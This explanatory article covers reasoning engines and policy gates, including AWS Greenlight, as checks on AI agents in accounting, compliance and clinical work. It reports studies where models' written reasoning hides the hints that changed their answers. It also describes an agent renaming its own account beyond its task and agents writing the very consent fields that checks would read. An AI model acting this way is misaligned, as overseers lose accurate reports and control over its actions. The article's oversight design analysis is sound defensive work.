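# Verifiable reasoning engines as a check on AI agents in compliance, clinical decision support and accounting

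## What a reasoning engine is and why it is proposed as a check on AI agents

A reasoning engine is a computer program that uses exact logic to derive conclusions from explicit rules and facts. Much of the work in compliance, medicine and accounting already follows explicit rules. For example, a payment above a certain sum needs a second signature, an allergy rules out a drug, and a cost is tax-deductible only if it served the business. An engine stores rules like these in a formal notation, as its rule base, and applies them to the facts of a case.

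Companies and researchers now propose such engines as a check on AI agents. Every agent is built on a language model, a neural network trained on text that produces answers by prediction rather than by applying stored rules. The model becomes an agent when it acts through tools, for example by posting a ledger entry or sending an order. A language model can make sense of a rambling email or a badly laid-out invoice, which no reasoning engine can do, but some of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones read as smoothly as the right ones. In a hybrid system, the language model reads the text and a reasoning engine draws or checks the conclusion. In direct answering, the purely neural alternative, the model reads both the rules and the case and gives the answer itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, sells hybrid checks. *Prove It, Part 2*, by AWS staff members Buliani,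 Chunawala and colleagues (2026), describes the engine as a layer of verification on top of the model's output.

### An expense claim, worked through

Suppose a company has three rules about expense claims.

- Rule 1: a claim of $500 or less is a small claim.
- Rule 2: a small claim with a receipt is payable.
- Rule 3: a claim without a receipt is not payable.

An employee files claim 17, and the file holds two facts.

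- Fact A: claim 17 is for $120.
- Fact B: claim 17 has a receipt.

The engine needs two steps. Rule 1 makes claim 17 a small claim because its amount, $120 (Fact A), is no more than $500. Rule 2 then makes the claim payable because it is small and has a receipt (Fact B). The engine's trace consists of these two steps, with the rules and facts used in each. Rule 3 is absent because it played no part. An auditor can redo both steps by hand, and anyone who objects to the result has to object to a particular rule or fact.

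Logicians call a statement entailed when it is true in every situation where the given rules and facts are all true. "Claim 17 is payable" is entailed here. If Fact B were instead "claim 17 has no receipt", the rules and facts would contradict the statement, because Rule 3 would make it false in every such situation. Without Fact B, the statement would be undetermined, because the remaining rules and facts would allow both situations with a receipt, where the claim is payable, and situations without one, where it is not.

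An $800 claim with a receipt is also undetermined, because none of the three rules covers a large claim with a receipt. Its file is complete, so someone has to write a new rule to settle it, whereas the earlier claim needs a missing document. Until then, the safe course in both cases is abstention, which means the system declines to decide and passes the case to a person.

### Engines that chain rules and engines that test conditions

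Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s, answers queries by chaining rules together. A programmer writes each rule as a conclusion followed by its conditions, so Rule 2 becomes `payable(C) :- small(C), receipt(C)`, or "C is payable if C is small and C has a receipt". A query sets a goal, such as `payable(claim17)`, and Prolog works backward from it (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*). It finds a rule whose conclusion matches the goal, makes that rule's conditions the new goals, and repeats this until it reaches facts or runs out of rules.

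Standard Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, so it gives the same "no" for a claim without a receipt and a claim whose file doesn't mention receipts. This works for a complete ledger, where an unrecorded payment was never made, but it works badly for a patient's history, where no mention of an allergy may only mean that nobody asked.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver instead decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. It proves a statement by showing that the statement's denial conflicts with the other conditions. To show that claim 17 is payable, a user enters the three rules, the two facts and the sentence "claim 17 is not payable". No situation satisfies all six, so the claim is payable. The user needs a second test, with "claim 17 is payable" in place of the denial, to tell the other outcomes apart.

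| Rules and facts plus "payable" | Rules and facts plus "not payable" | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| can hold together | cannot hold together | "payable" is entailed |
| cannot hold together | can hold together | "payable" is contradicted |
| can hold together | can hold together | "payable" is undetermined |
| cannot hold together | cannot hold together | the rules and facts conflict among themselves |

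Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, built a hybrid system of this kind for insurance claims at the Austrian company Otera. When the solver proves that the policy covers a claim, it also returns an "unsat core", a subset of the rules and facts that is enough for the proof and serves the same purpose as a Prolog trace. When the proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample, a situation that fits all the rules but in which the policy does not cover the claim. But their system runs only the test with the denial and counts every failed proof as "not covered". A claimant who left out a document therefore gets the same answer as one the policy excludes, unless a person looks at the counterexample and notices what is missing.

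### What proponents expect from an engine

The first attraction is repeatability. An engine given the same rules and facts produces the same result every time, whereas a language model may not, even with its randomness setting at zero. Peer and Stabinger ran the same 130 travel insurance claims repeatedly. The accuracy of direct answering varied with a standard deviation of 1.18 percentage points, while the accuracy of their hybrid of language model and engine did not vary. The engine explains only part of this consistency, because they had also limited the language model to identifying people, objects and relations in the claim, a task narrow enough for it to produce the same output each time. Repeatable results can still be wrong. Before anyone corrected its rules, the hybrid got about 27% of the claims wrong in every run.

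Proponents also value being able to trace a conclusion to rules. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations written after a decision, which may not match how the system reached it, from steps produced by the computation itself. The trace for claim 17 is of the second kind, because the engine could not reach the conclusion without Rule 2.

A reasoning engine's rules can also be corrected directly. If the company lowers the limit in Rule 1 from $500 to $100, one number changes, and claim 17 no longer counts as a small claim. Guo and colleagues contrast this with purely neural systems, where fixing an error usually means retraining. That comparison is a little unfair to direct answering, because a language model that reads the rules from its instructions can also be corrected without retraining, by editing the instructions. Peer and Stabinger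 argue more convincingly that editing one instruction can unpredictably change how the model treats the others. In their test, they compared the drafted rules with the policy text and fixed missing clauses, missing concepts and vague definitions. Each kind of repair added between four and five percentage points, and accuracy on the travel claims rose from 72.94% to 87.17%. They made these repairs themselves, on data that is not public, so the figures show what careful correction can achieve but are little evidence of what a busy claims department would achieve.

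### Why a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe what produced the answer. Storing it is therefore no substitute for using an engine, even though it would be simpler and the text looks much like a trace.

One way to test this is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Young added six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion of which answer the user preferred. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The worst model acknowledged it in 39.7% of these cases and the best in 89.9%. By a cruder keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in their preliminary thinking but in only 28.6% in the answer text, which is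 often the only part a user sees or a company keeps. The exact rates depend on the method of judging. In earlier work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results almost 13 percentage points apart.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by planting errors in that reasoning. They took correct solutions by a small model, Gemma-2-9B, changed a number or an operation in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school-level arithmetic problems, only 3.9% of the continuations followed the error to a wrong answer. The rest reached the right answer, mostly without mentioning the error, so the written step had not determined the result. On harder multistep arithmetic, 64.5% followed the error. How much the answer depends on the written reasoning therefore varies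 with the task.

A reader of a model's reasoning cannot easily tell which steps affected the final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by restarting a model many times just before and just after the step and comparing how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences of self-doubt looked almost alike, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models judging the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance the measurements allowed. These experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, and larger models may differ. Still, a reviewer who reads a model's reasoning has a plausible account with no guarantee that the answer depended on it, whereas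 a reasoning engine is built so that its answer does depend on its stated reasoning.

### Errors that add up over many steps

The best-known argument for checking AI agents is that small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that closes a month's accounts may take hundreds of actions. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a run of *N* steps is free of error is *p*^*N*. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, for a run of a thousand steps. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, used this example at the company's 2026 conference when presenting Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against rules. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports his figure as about 35%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that if the failure rate is constant, doubling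 the length of a task squares the chance of success, so two thousand steps bring it down to about 14%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at the next. It also assumes that nobody, including the agent, corrects an error, and that a single error is enough to make the whole run fail.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption at Postman, a software company. They gave 19 models office-style jobs that require calls to other programs, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single jobs. On the longest chains, their pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-job rates. Part of this gap may arise because the jobs were only sparsely linked and an efficient run could finish a 20-job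 chain in about 14 calls, so completing a chain did not require 20 separate successes. Real work is often like this too. Garman's 35% is better read as an illustration of how small rates add up than as a forecast for any actual agent.

Other evidence also suggests that agents can't be relied on to catch their own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Errors were typically introduced in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover from errors and succeed. But the agents in these runs often left usable evidence unused, and a check outside the agent could act on it.

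How much a check helps depends on more than how many errors it catches. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) extends the formula. Let *c* be the share of errors that the check catches, *r* the share of caught errors that the system then repairs, *f* the share of correct steps that set off a false alarm, and *b* the share of false alarms that lead the system to spoil a correct step. The chance that a step comes out right is then

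*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

Suppose a check catches 90% of the errors in the thousand-step run and the system repairs all of them. Without false alarms, *p*′ is 0.9999 and the run's chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. If the check also raises a false alarm on 1% of correct steps, and one in ten of those alarms does damage, the chance falls to 33%, which is worse than with no check. When errors are rare, almost every step the check examines is correct, so even a small rate of false alarms can cancel the check's benefit.

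A reasoning engine can catch only errors that break a rule in its rule base. Wang et al. describe an agent whose task was to ask a colleague a question over the company chat. The agent renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. A gate is a check outside the agent that blocks an action unless the rules allow it. It could have stopped the renaming, because the task gave the agent no authority to change user accounts. It could have stopped the misdirected message only if somebody had thought to write a rule about recipients beforehand.

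### Earlier rule-based systems

The idea of using formal rules to make expert decisions predates the current interest in AI agents by half a century. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that chained several hundred rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections and could list the rules behind its advice. Its logic was not exact, because it attached degrees of certainty to its conclusions. Doctors never used it routinely. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues in London published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, which could determine from the facts about a person whether they were a citizen. Jurayj and colleagues list similar efforts for Canadian and American law, and say Prolog appeals to lawyers because its rules stay readable to people.

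Hand-built rule bases nonetheless spread less than their makers had hoped. Guo and colleagues name two obstacles: the difficulty of scaling such systems up and the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the slow work of turning knowledge from experts and documents into formal rules. A test collection that Jurayj and colleagues use shows how much labour this takes. Its makers took nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguities, and 376 invented cases, and translated them all into Prolog by hand. Prolog then solves the cases without difficulty, but no tax office could translate millions of returns by hand. Language models can now do much of this translation, for both cases and rules, which is why the old idea looks practical again, although they also introduce errors of their own.

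### Where a hybrid can still go wrong

Exact inference ensures only that the conclusion follows from the rules and facts. The rules or facts can still be wrong, and the result can still be used incorrectly.

The rules may not be faithful to the meaning of the original text. If the company's written policy sets a $500 limit per trip, but Rule 1 applies it per claim, an employee can split an $800 trip into two claims and the engine will correctly derive that both are payable. The 14 points that Peer and Stabinger gained by repairing rules give an idea of how much can go wrong. A person or model can misinterpret the text while translating it into formal notation, so Garman's assurance that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" holds only for rules already in that notation.

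The facts may be wrong as well. If a language model reads $1,120 as $120, or mistakes a restaurant's booking confirmation for a receipt, the engine reasons correctly from a false premise and approves a claim it should have rejected, and the trace shows no faulty step. Peer and Stabinger call their design immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document, because the engine accepts only facts in a fixed vocabulary and never new rules. They concede that an attacker might still alter the facts, which would be enough to get an expense claim paid.

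Finally, errors can occur when the AI agent reports the engine's result or acts on it. The engine may return "undetermined" and the language model may tell the employee that the company has refused the claim. An agent may pay claim 71 instead of claim 17. Such errors were common in Wan and colleagues' tests. On the 20-job chains, excluding those that no model could pass, 77% of the failing runs left the underlying systems in the correct final state and went wrong only in the answer they returned. The grading was strict, and a run failed if it surrounded the right number with prose or left out a reference identifier. A human reader might have been able to use such an answer, but a payment system that requires the number alone would not.

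## Choosing what the engine decides and where it sits

Before writing rules in formal notation, someone has to decide which parts of the work the engine will settle and when it will run. An engine can apply a spending limit, but it cannot determine whether a hotel's price was reasonable. Which mistakes it catches when applying the limit depends on whether it works out the answer itself, checks what a language model has written, or controls access to the payment system.

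### Which conditions a program can settle

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is settled only when somebody judges what a person did. "File by 30 April" is a rule and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, applies a similar distinction to the conditions that AI agents must obey. A condition is checkable ("decidable" in Rhodes's terms) if a fixed procedure can produce the exact answer from stated facts, without interpretation, weighing of degree or value judgment. Checkability does not depend on difficulty. Adding up 4,000 ledger entries is tedious but checkable, whereas identifying an insult takes judgment even when it is obvious to every reader.

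Many rules mix the two. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted a rule on cyberattacks against listed companies. As adopted, it requires a company to report a material incident within four business days of concluding that it is material, and to reach that conclusion "without unreasonable delay". The company may postpone the report if the Attorney General notifies the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

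| Condition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The incident is material | judgment |
| The company reached its conclusion without unreasonable delay | judgment |
| The company filed the report within four business days of its conclusion | two dates and a calendar |
| The Attorney General has notified the SEC in writing | a search for the notice |
| The report covers the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing | judgment, although a program can check that no section is empty |

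The Attorney General has to judge whether publication is dangerous, but the company only needs to know whether the notice exists. Similarly, the deadline runs from the day people at the company reach their conclusion. A builder can use the same approach for any vague term. A person makes the judgment, the system records who made it and when, and the engine checks that the record exists and that the next steps happened on time.

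The alternative is to replace the vague term with a number. A company might treat any conflict of interest worth more than $10,000 as material. The engine can then run without human input, but it will get some cases wrong both above and below the threshold. The number is also the company's own interpretation of the law, so someone with authority has to take responsibility for it. Rhodes cites psychiatry as a warning, because more specific diagnostic criteria increased agreement among clinicians without making their diagnoses more valid.

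Clinical rules vary in the same way. A rule against prescribing metformin, a diabetes drug, to patients whose estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30 needs only a lab result, once someone has decided how recent the result must be. A rule to stop a blood thinner after "clinically significant" bleeding needs a clinician to assess the bleeding first. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda observes that in customer service, finance staff can cap refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

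An engine can handle more when rules are split into separate conditions. For Rhodes's study, a person sorted 53 whole rules from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokerage firms, and classed 20 (38%) as checkable. A language model classed 153 of 231 separate conditions (66%) from FINRA guidance and the EU's AI Act as checkable. The comparison is rough because the labellers differed, but it fits the SEC example, where the rule as a whole needs judgment but two of its five conditions do not.

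### Whether a language model can do the sorting

A small team can sort the rules in an expense policy by hand in an afternoon. Banks and hospitals face far more text. Rhodes cites a count of over a million binding restrictions in the US Code of Federal Regulations. Teams may want to let a language model do the sorting while the agent runs, and many systems that pass only the hard questions to a more careful judge already depend on a model to recognize which questions are hard.

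Some sorting mistakes are more serious than others. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. If the system uses a simple program to judge whether a conflict is "material", the program may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice the violations it misses. Rhodes calls this over-claiming. If the system instead uses a language model to check whether three business days have passed, it wastes a little money comparing two dates.

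Rhodes had four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) label 832 conditions as checkable or as needing judgment. Including repeats with different instructions and wordings, they produced about 22,000 labels. Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases but between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory conditions. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 checkable, while Llama called 145 checkable.

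No model was reliably the most cautious. On regulatory text, GPT-4o over-claimed on 1% of the conditions that needed judgment. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, its rate was 71%, the highest of the four models. All four over-claimed more on the agent's rules, which Rhodes attributes to the rules' mechanical wording. One rule forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A database lookup seems enough to check this, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the lookup would show only what the agent had entered.

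More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but the new agreements were often wrong. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But on the 71 regulatory conditions where the models newly agreed, they were right only 57.7% of the time. Calling all of those conditions checkable would have scored 74.6%. When Rhodes swapped in eight other equally correct examples, accuracy on the newly agreed conditions rose to 75.9%, so the result depended heavily on which examples the instructions contained.

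Agreement among the four models is more reliable when they err in different directions. When all four called a regulatory condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but requiring all four to agree missed about four-fifths of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models shared a bias, 7 of the 41 conditions they all called checkable needed judgment.

Rhodes therefore proposes testing the check itself. A language model drafts a check for each condition, and a program runs it on sample records of the agent's actions. The check must read fields that the agent cannot write, and its result must change when those fields change but not when the program merely rewords the record. On the credit agent's rules, this procedure admitted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. It made fewer errors than unanimity, but its precision was hardly better (85% against 83%) and it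 automated half as much. A check can also pass every test and cover only part of its condition. The check drafted for one of the agent's obligations covered only one of its three clauses.

Some of these figures are unreliable. A language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text, even though the study was testing whether language models can supply them. On the 53 FINRA rules with human labels, the models agreed with one another similarly poorly, but all of them leaned toward caution, so the opposite biases did not reappear. The over-claiming rates for the credit agent are based on 24 conditions from one company. The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024. Rhodes later added a small model trained to reason at length, which over-claimed on 92% of those 24 conditions, but a small model's results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

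Rhodes concludes that builders should set the boundary in advance instead of having a model redraw it at every action. That advice holds even if newer models sort much better, because a list people have reviewed once is easier to audit than thousands of decisions made while the agent runs. A model can still write the first draft of the list.

### One invoice and three placements

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers under three checkable rules.

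- Supplier rule: the money must go to an account on the list of approved suppliers.
- Order rule: the amount must match the purchase order.
- Approval rule: a payment above $10,000 needs a manager's approval.

Company policy also requires reasonable prices. For large payments, the manager who approves the payment judges whether the price is reasonable, and for small ones, whoever placed the order does. An approved supplier sends a $12,400 invoice for 40 office chairs. The amount matches the order, but no manager has approved the payment yet.

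**The engine computes the answer.** The language model only supplies facts. It reads the invoice and fills in the supplier, the account, the amount and the order number. The engine takes the order and any approval from the company's systems, applies the rules and determines that the company may not pay yet. Peer and Stabinger's insurance system divides the work in much the same way.

The conclusion always follows from the rules and the facts, and the model cannot apply the wrong limit because the engine applies it. But if the model misreads $12,400 as $2,400, the approval rule no longer applies. Only the order rule then catches the mistake, because it uses the amount on the order, which comes from a source the model did not have to read. Builders who want protection against misreading should look for second sources of this kind.

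This placement needs the fullest rule base because the engine must be able to reach an answer in every ordinary case. If nobody has written a rule for invoices in a foreign currency, a clerk must handle each one from the beginning. If the system abstains on one invoice in five, people must handle those invoices, which are probably the ones that take the longest to process.

**The engine checks an answer that the model has written.** The model reads the policy and the invoice and drafts a reply to the accounts clerk. The system translates the reply into formal statements, and the engine tests them against the rules. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks work this way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

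If the draft reply tells the clerk to pay the $12,400 today because no approval is necessary, the engine finds that this contradicts the approval rule. The system can then withhold the reply or return it to the model for correction. A sentence that the rules do not cover, such as a remark that this supplier tolerates late payment, goes through unchecked. A sentence that the system translates wrongly may also go through unchecked. The engine checks only the text of the reply, so an agent can write a correct reply and then transfer the money to the wrong account. This placement suits work whose product is text, such as answering employees' questions about leave or drafting letters to customers.

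Abstention is least disruptive here because the system can still show its existing answer, with a note that the engine could not confirm it. But having an answer also makes the abstention easy to ignore. If half of all replies carry the note, clerks will soon stop reading it, and the unconfirmed replies will be no safer than direct answers.

**The engine gates each action.** The agent works freely until it tries to act. A request to the payment system, for example, names a tool and gives values for a few fields, such as the receiving account and the amount. Frank Dickson, another analyst in CBINEWS's report, points out that logic handles such structured requests very well. No language model has to interpret them, which removes one source of error. When the agent asks to transfer $12,400, the engine finds no approval and blocks the transfer, whatever the agent's reasoning.

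A gate can work with a partial rule base because it only has to determine whether a payment breaks a rule, not whether the company owes the money. It therefore guarantees only that no transfer passing through it breaks the stated rules, provided the information it uses is true.

A gate normally blocks any action it cannot establish is allowed, and this may happen in the middle of a job. When it blocks a payment, the agent may already have posted the invoice to the ledger and told the supplier to expect the money, so somebody has to find the half-finished work and complete or undo it. The delay may result in a late fee. In a hospital, a blocked order may keep a patient from a drug they need, so blocking when in doubt is not necessarily the safe choice.

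The placements differ most clearly in which mistakes they stop.

| Mistake | Engine computes the answer | Engine checks the reply | Engine gates the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses an approval limit of $15,000 | has no effect | caught | blocked |
| The model reads $12,400 as $2,400 | caught by the order rule | caught if the system looks up the order | blocked if the gate can look up the order |
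| The model concludes that a payable invoice is not payable | has no effect | caught | missed |
| The agent sends the money to a different approved supplier | missed | missed | blocked only if a rule ties the account to the order |

A company can combine them. One engine could determine that the chairs can be paid for once the manager has approved them, and a gate could then block any transfer that doesn't match the account and amount the engine cleared.

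### AWS Greenlight

AWS launched Greenlight, a service for building gates, on 1 December 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it is available as a preview. AWS had already announced the basic mechanism in March. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks each one against the customer's policies. Greenlight adds help with writing those policies and analysis of them before they take effect.

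*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a company sets policies for an agent in Greenlight. The agent starts without access to any tool or network destination, and a team at the company chooses which connections to open. A language model then drafts policies from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight's engine checks the drafts for conflicts with one another, and the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block. Once people approve the policies, Greenlight installs them in the gateway or in Strands Box, a closed environment for running agents. Both enforce the policies outside the agent's software, where the agent cannot edit them.

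Each policy either permits or forbids something. According to *Temporal policies*, part of AWS's documentation for the gateway, a request succeeds only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Bellamkonda asks what Greenlight does when an agent attempts something no rule covers. In the gateway, at least, the request fails, so a company that wants a person to take over at that point has to plan for it.

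Some policies depend on what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example of a policy that lets a transfer tool send money only to an account that a lookup tool returned in the same session within the past hour.

| What the agent requests | Decision |
|---|---|
| a transfer with no earlier lookup | deny |
| a lookup, then a transfer to the account it returned | allow |
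| a lookup, then a transfer to a different account | deny |

The account number comes from the lookup tool, not the agent, so the policy meets Rhodes's requirement that a check read only what the agent cannot write. The company with the $12,400 invoice could check approvals the same way. The agent would first have to query the approvals system, and the gate would permit the transfer only if the query had returned an approval for the same account and amount.

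Other common accounting rules fit less well. A policy can count approvals but cannot verify that they came from different people, so it cannot by itself enforce a rule that two managers must sign. A spending cap adds up transfers within one session, so it cannot enforce a daily limit if a company's agent handles each invoice in a separate session. The gateway's memory for such conditions also covers at most the last 24 hours. If a manager approves the chairs on Monday and payment is due on Thursday, the gate needs a fresh lookup of the approval.

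An engine can find a conflict between two policies before it affects a customer, by showing that a single request matches both. Suppose one policy permits refunds of up to $500 without approval and another forbids any refund without approval. The prohibition takes precedence, so an unapproved $300 refund fails, and the people who wrote the permission may not find out until a customer complains.

Risky combinations of permissions are harder to spot. An agent may need to read customer records for one job and email outside addresses for another, and with both permissions it could email the records to the wrong person. Dickson reports that Greenlight's engine searches the possible orders of tool calls for any sequence that breaks a rule, whereas ordinary testing covers only the sequences somebody thought to try. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported that the formal analysis available for AWS's simpler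 policies could not be used on policies that depend on earlier actions. Greenlight's search would fill that gap if it works as described, though Dickson adds that some checks end without a conclusion.

**Replaying recorded calls** against a proposed policy is a more modest test than the proofs, and following it takes no knowledge of logic. If last month's log holds 900 legitimate transfers and the policy would have blocked 60 of them, the team can examine those 60 before the policy takes effect. False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare, so replay may be as useful as the proofs. However, a log contains only what the agent has already done, which is very little for a new agent. The gateway can also run a policy in log-only mode, which records what the policy would decide without blocking anything.

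*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Preethi C N, a director at AWS, as saying the service provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This is plausible as a claim about enforcement, because comparing an amount with a limit involves no prediction. The missing 0.1% of enforcement is easy to confuse with the 0.1% error rate in Garman's thousand-step example, but that rate covers all mistakes, including those that break no rule. For example, a permitted payment can still settle the wrong invoice or pay for chairs that never arrived.

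The proofs also rest on assumptions, which Dickson credits AWS with documenting candidly. They assume that tools correctly report what they did, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. A proof can establish that a set of rules is consistent, but not that the rules are the right ones. Wheatley reports that companies will have to test each rule only once. One test could be enough for a rule's logic, but it cannot establish whether the rule will still suit the business a year later, and AWS designed Greenlight to propose updates for that reason.

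AWS has used automated reasoning on its own infrastructure for more than ten years, for example to determine who can reach data stored in its cloud. But those questions concern access, where terms have precise definitions. Evidence from business use is thin so far. Pogorelec writes that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies, and that Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow airline policy. Presidio, an IT services company, told Millward that it had been experimenting with an early version. None of the three companies gives a count of errors stopped or of legitimate actions blocked, and a buyer would need both to judge whether the gate is worth having. Support for systems of several cooperating agents is still only planned.

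### Building rules in or checking afterwards

A gate is one form of "compliance by construction", which means designing a workflow so that it cannot take a forbidden step. A payment program can go further and offer no "pay" button until the payment is approved. The usual alternative is to let the work proceed and check it later, as auditors do when they sample a year's payments.

The main argument for building rules into the workflow is that they can stop a harmful action before it happens. A company may never recover money sent to the wrong account, and a nurse cannot take back an injection. A built-in rule also applies to every payment, whereas reviewing a sample may miss the bad one. The workflow can record evidence of compliance as it runs, for instance in an append-only ledger, so nobody has to reconstruct it months later. Having a person approve every action would also prevent harm,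 but Bellamkonda notes that people who do this all day start to overlook things.

The main objection to built-in rules is that a mistake in one is repeated in every case. If somebody enters the approval limit as $100,000 instead of $10,000, the gate will pass a year of unapproved payments without raising an alarm. Built-in rules also work badly for real exceptions, such as an emergency repair at night when no manager is available.

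For these reasons, supporters of compliance by construction want later checks as well. A review of large payments would reveal the mistyped limit. Later checks can also find omissions. A gate examines only the actions an agent attempts, so it misses an invoice the agent never paid or a disclosure it never sent, even though the deadlines can be checked. A nightly search for overdue items would find both.

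Vague terms are another reason to review a decision later, because the facts needed to apply them often arrive late. For the chairs, the gate can ensure that a manager approved the $12,400. A reviewer should judge whether the price was reasonable once the delivery note and other suppliers' quotes are available.

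## Turning written rules into logic and vetting the result

After a team has chosen the conditions that an engine will decide, someone has to translate them from ordinary language into the engine's notation. Researchers call this step formalization, and call the result faithful if it means the same as the original text. No program can determine that outright, because the original text has no exact meaning to compare with the rules. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues) therefore distinguishes the goal, sameness of meaning, from the checks a program can compute, which only approximate it. A builder needs several such checks, and someone who knows the subject has to make the final judgment.

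### From a document to a rule base

The Policy Model Creator, a tool in AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, drafts a rule base from a company's own documents. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes the tool's steps, and AWS's customer instructions cover the work people do around it.

Language models make more mistakes when a document is long and full of distractions, so the creator first splits the text into passages and formalizes each one separately. Customers have to split very long documents themselves, because AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* sets a limit of 50,000 characters per document. It also recommends starting with one topic, such as parental leave, and adding others once that works. Customers can also have a language model rewrite rambling prose as numbered if-then sentences and list the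 places where the original is unclear. A person then has to compare the rewrite with the original, because the model may drop an exception or invent a rule.

A language model looks in each passage for statements that it can express in logic. It defines variables to hold the facts of a case and gives each one a type. For example, `isFullTime` is true or false, `tenureMonths` is a whole number, and `leaveType` takes one value from a fixed list. Types need some thought because they limit which cases the rule base can represent. If `customerType` must be either "veteran" or "teacher", the rule base can't describe a customer who is both.

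Each variable also needs a plain-language description, because a language model will use it to match people's questions to variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives "How long the employee has worked" as an example of a bad description. A good one defines the value as complete months of continuous employment, with two years converted to 24 and new hires set to 0. AWS warns that with the vague version, "2 years" may become `tenureMonths = 2`, and the engine will then treat somebody with two years' service as a recent hire.

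Next come the rules. Suppose a staff handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months of service. In the notation of AWS's solver, which puts each operator before the things it applies to, the rule is

`(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

where the arrow means "if … then". Small slips matter here. In AWS's own best-practice guide, a comment describes a similar rule as covering employees with "12+ months", but the rule beneath it requires more than 12, so it leaves out anyone on their first anniversary. A worse slip is to lose the "if" part altogether. The bare line `eligibleForParentalLeave` makes everyone eligible, and any case in which somebody is not eligible then contradicts the rule base. Lines without conditions are safe only for things that are always true, for example that a credit score lies between 300 and 850.

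Even the correct rule gives no grounds for finding anyone ineligible, so the engine returns "undetermined" for a part-time employee. Most readers of the handbook would conclude that part-timers do not get the leave. If the company means that, the rule base needs a second rule making them ineligible, and whoever adds it is interpreting the handbook.

Because the creator formalizes passages separately, it may produce both `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService` for the same quantity. It looks for variables with similar wording, merges them, and renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning. It can miss a duplicate, in which case a rule about one variable has no effect on a question translated using the other. It can also merge variables that should stay separate. If it merged an airline's departure delay with its arrival delay, every rule that used either one would change.

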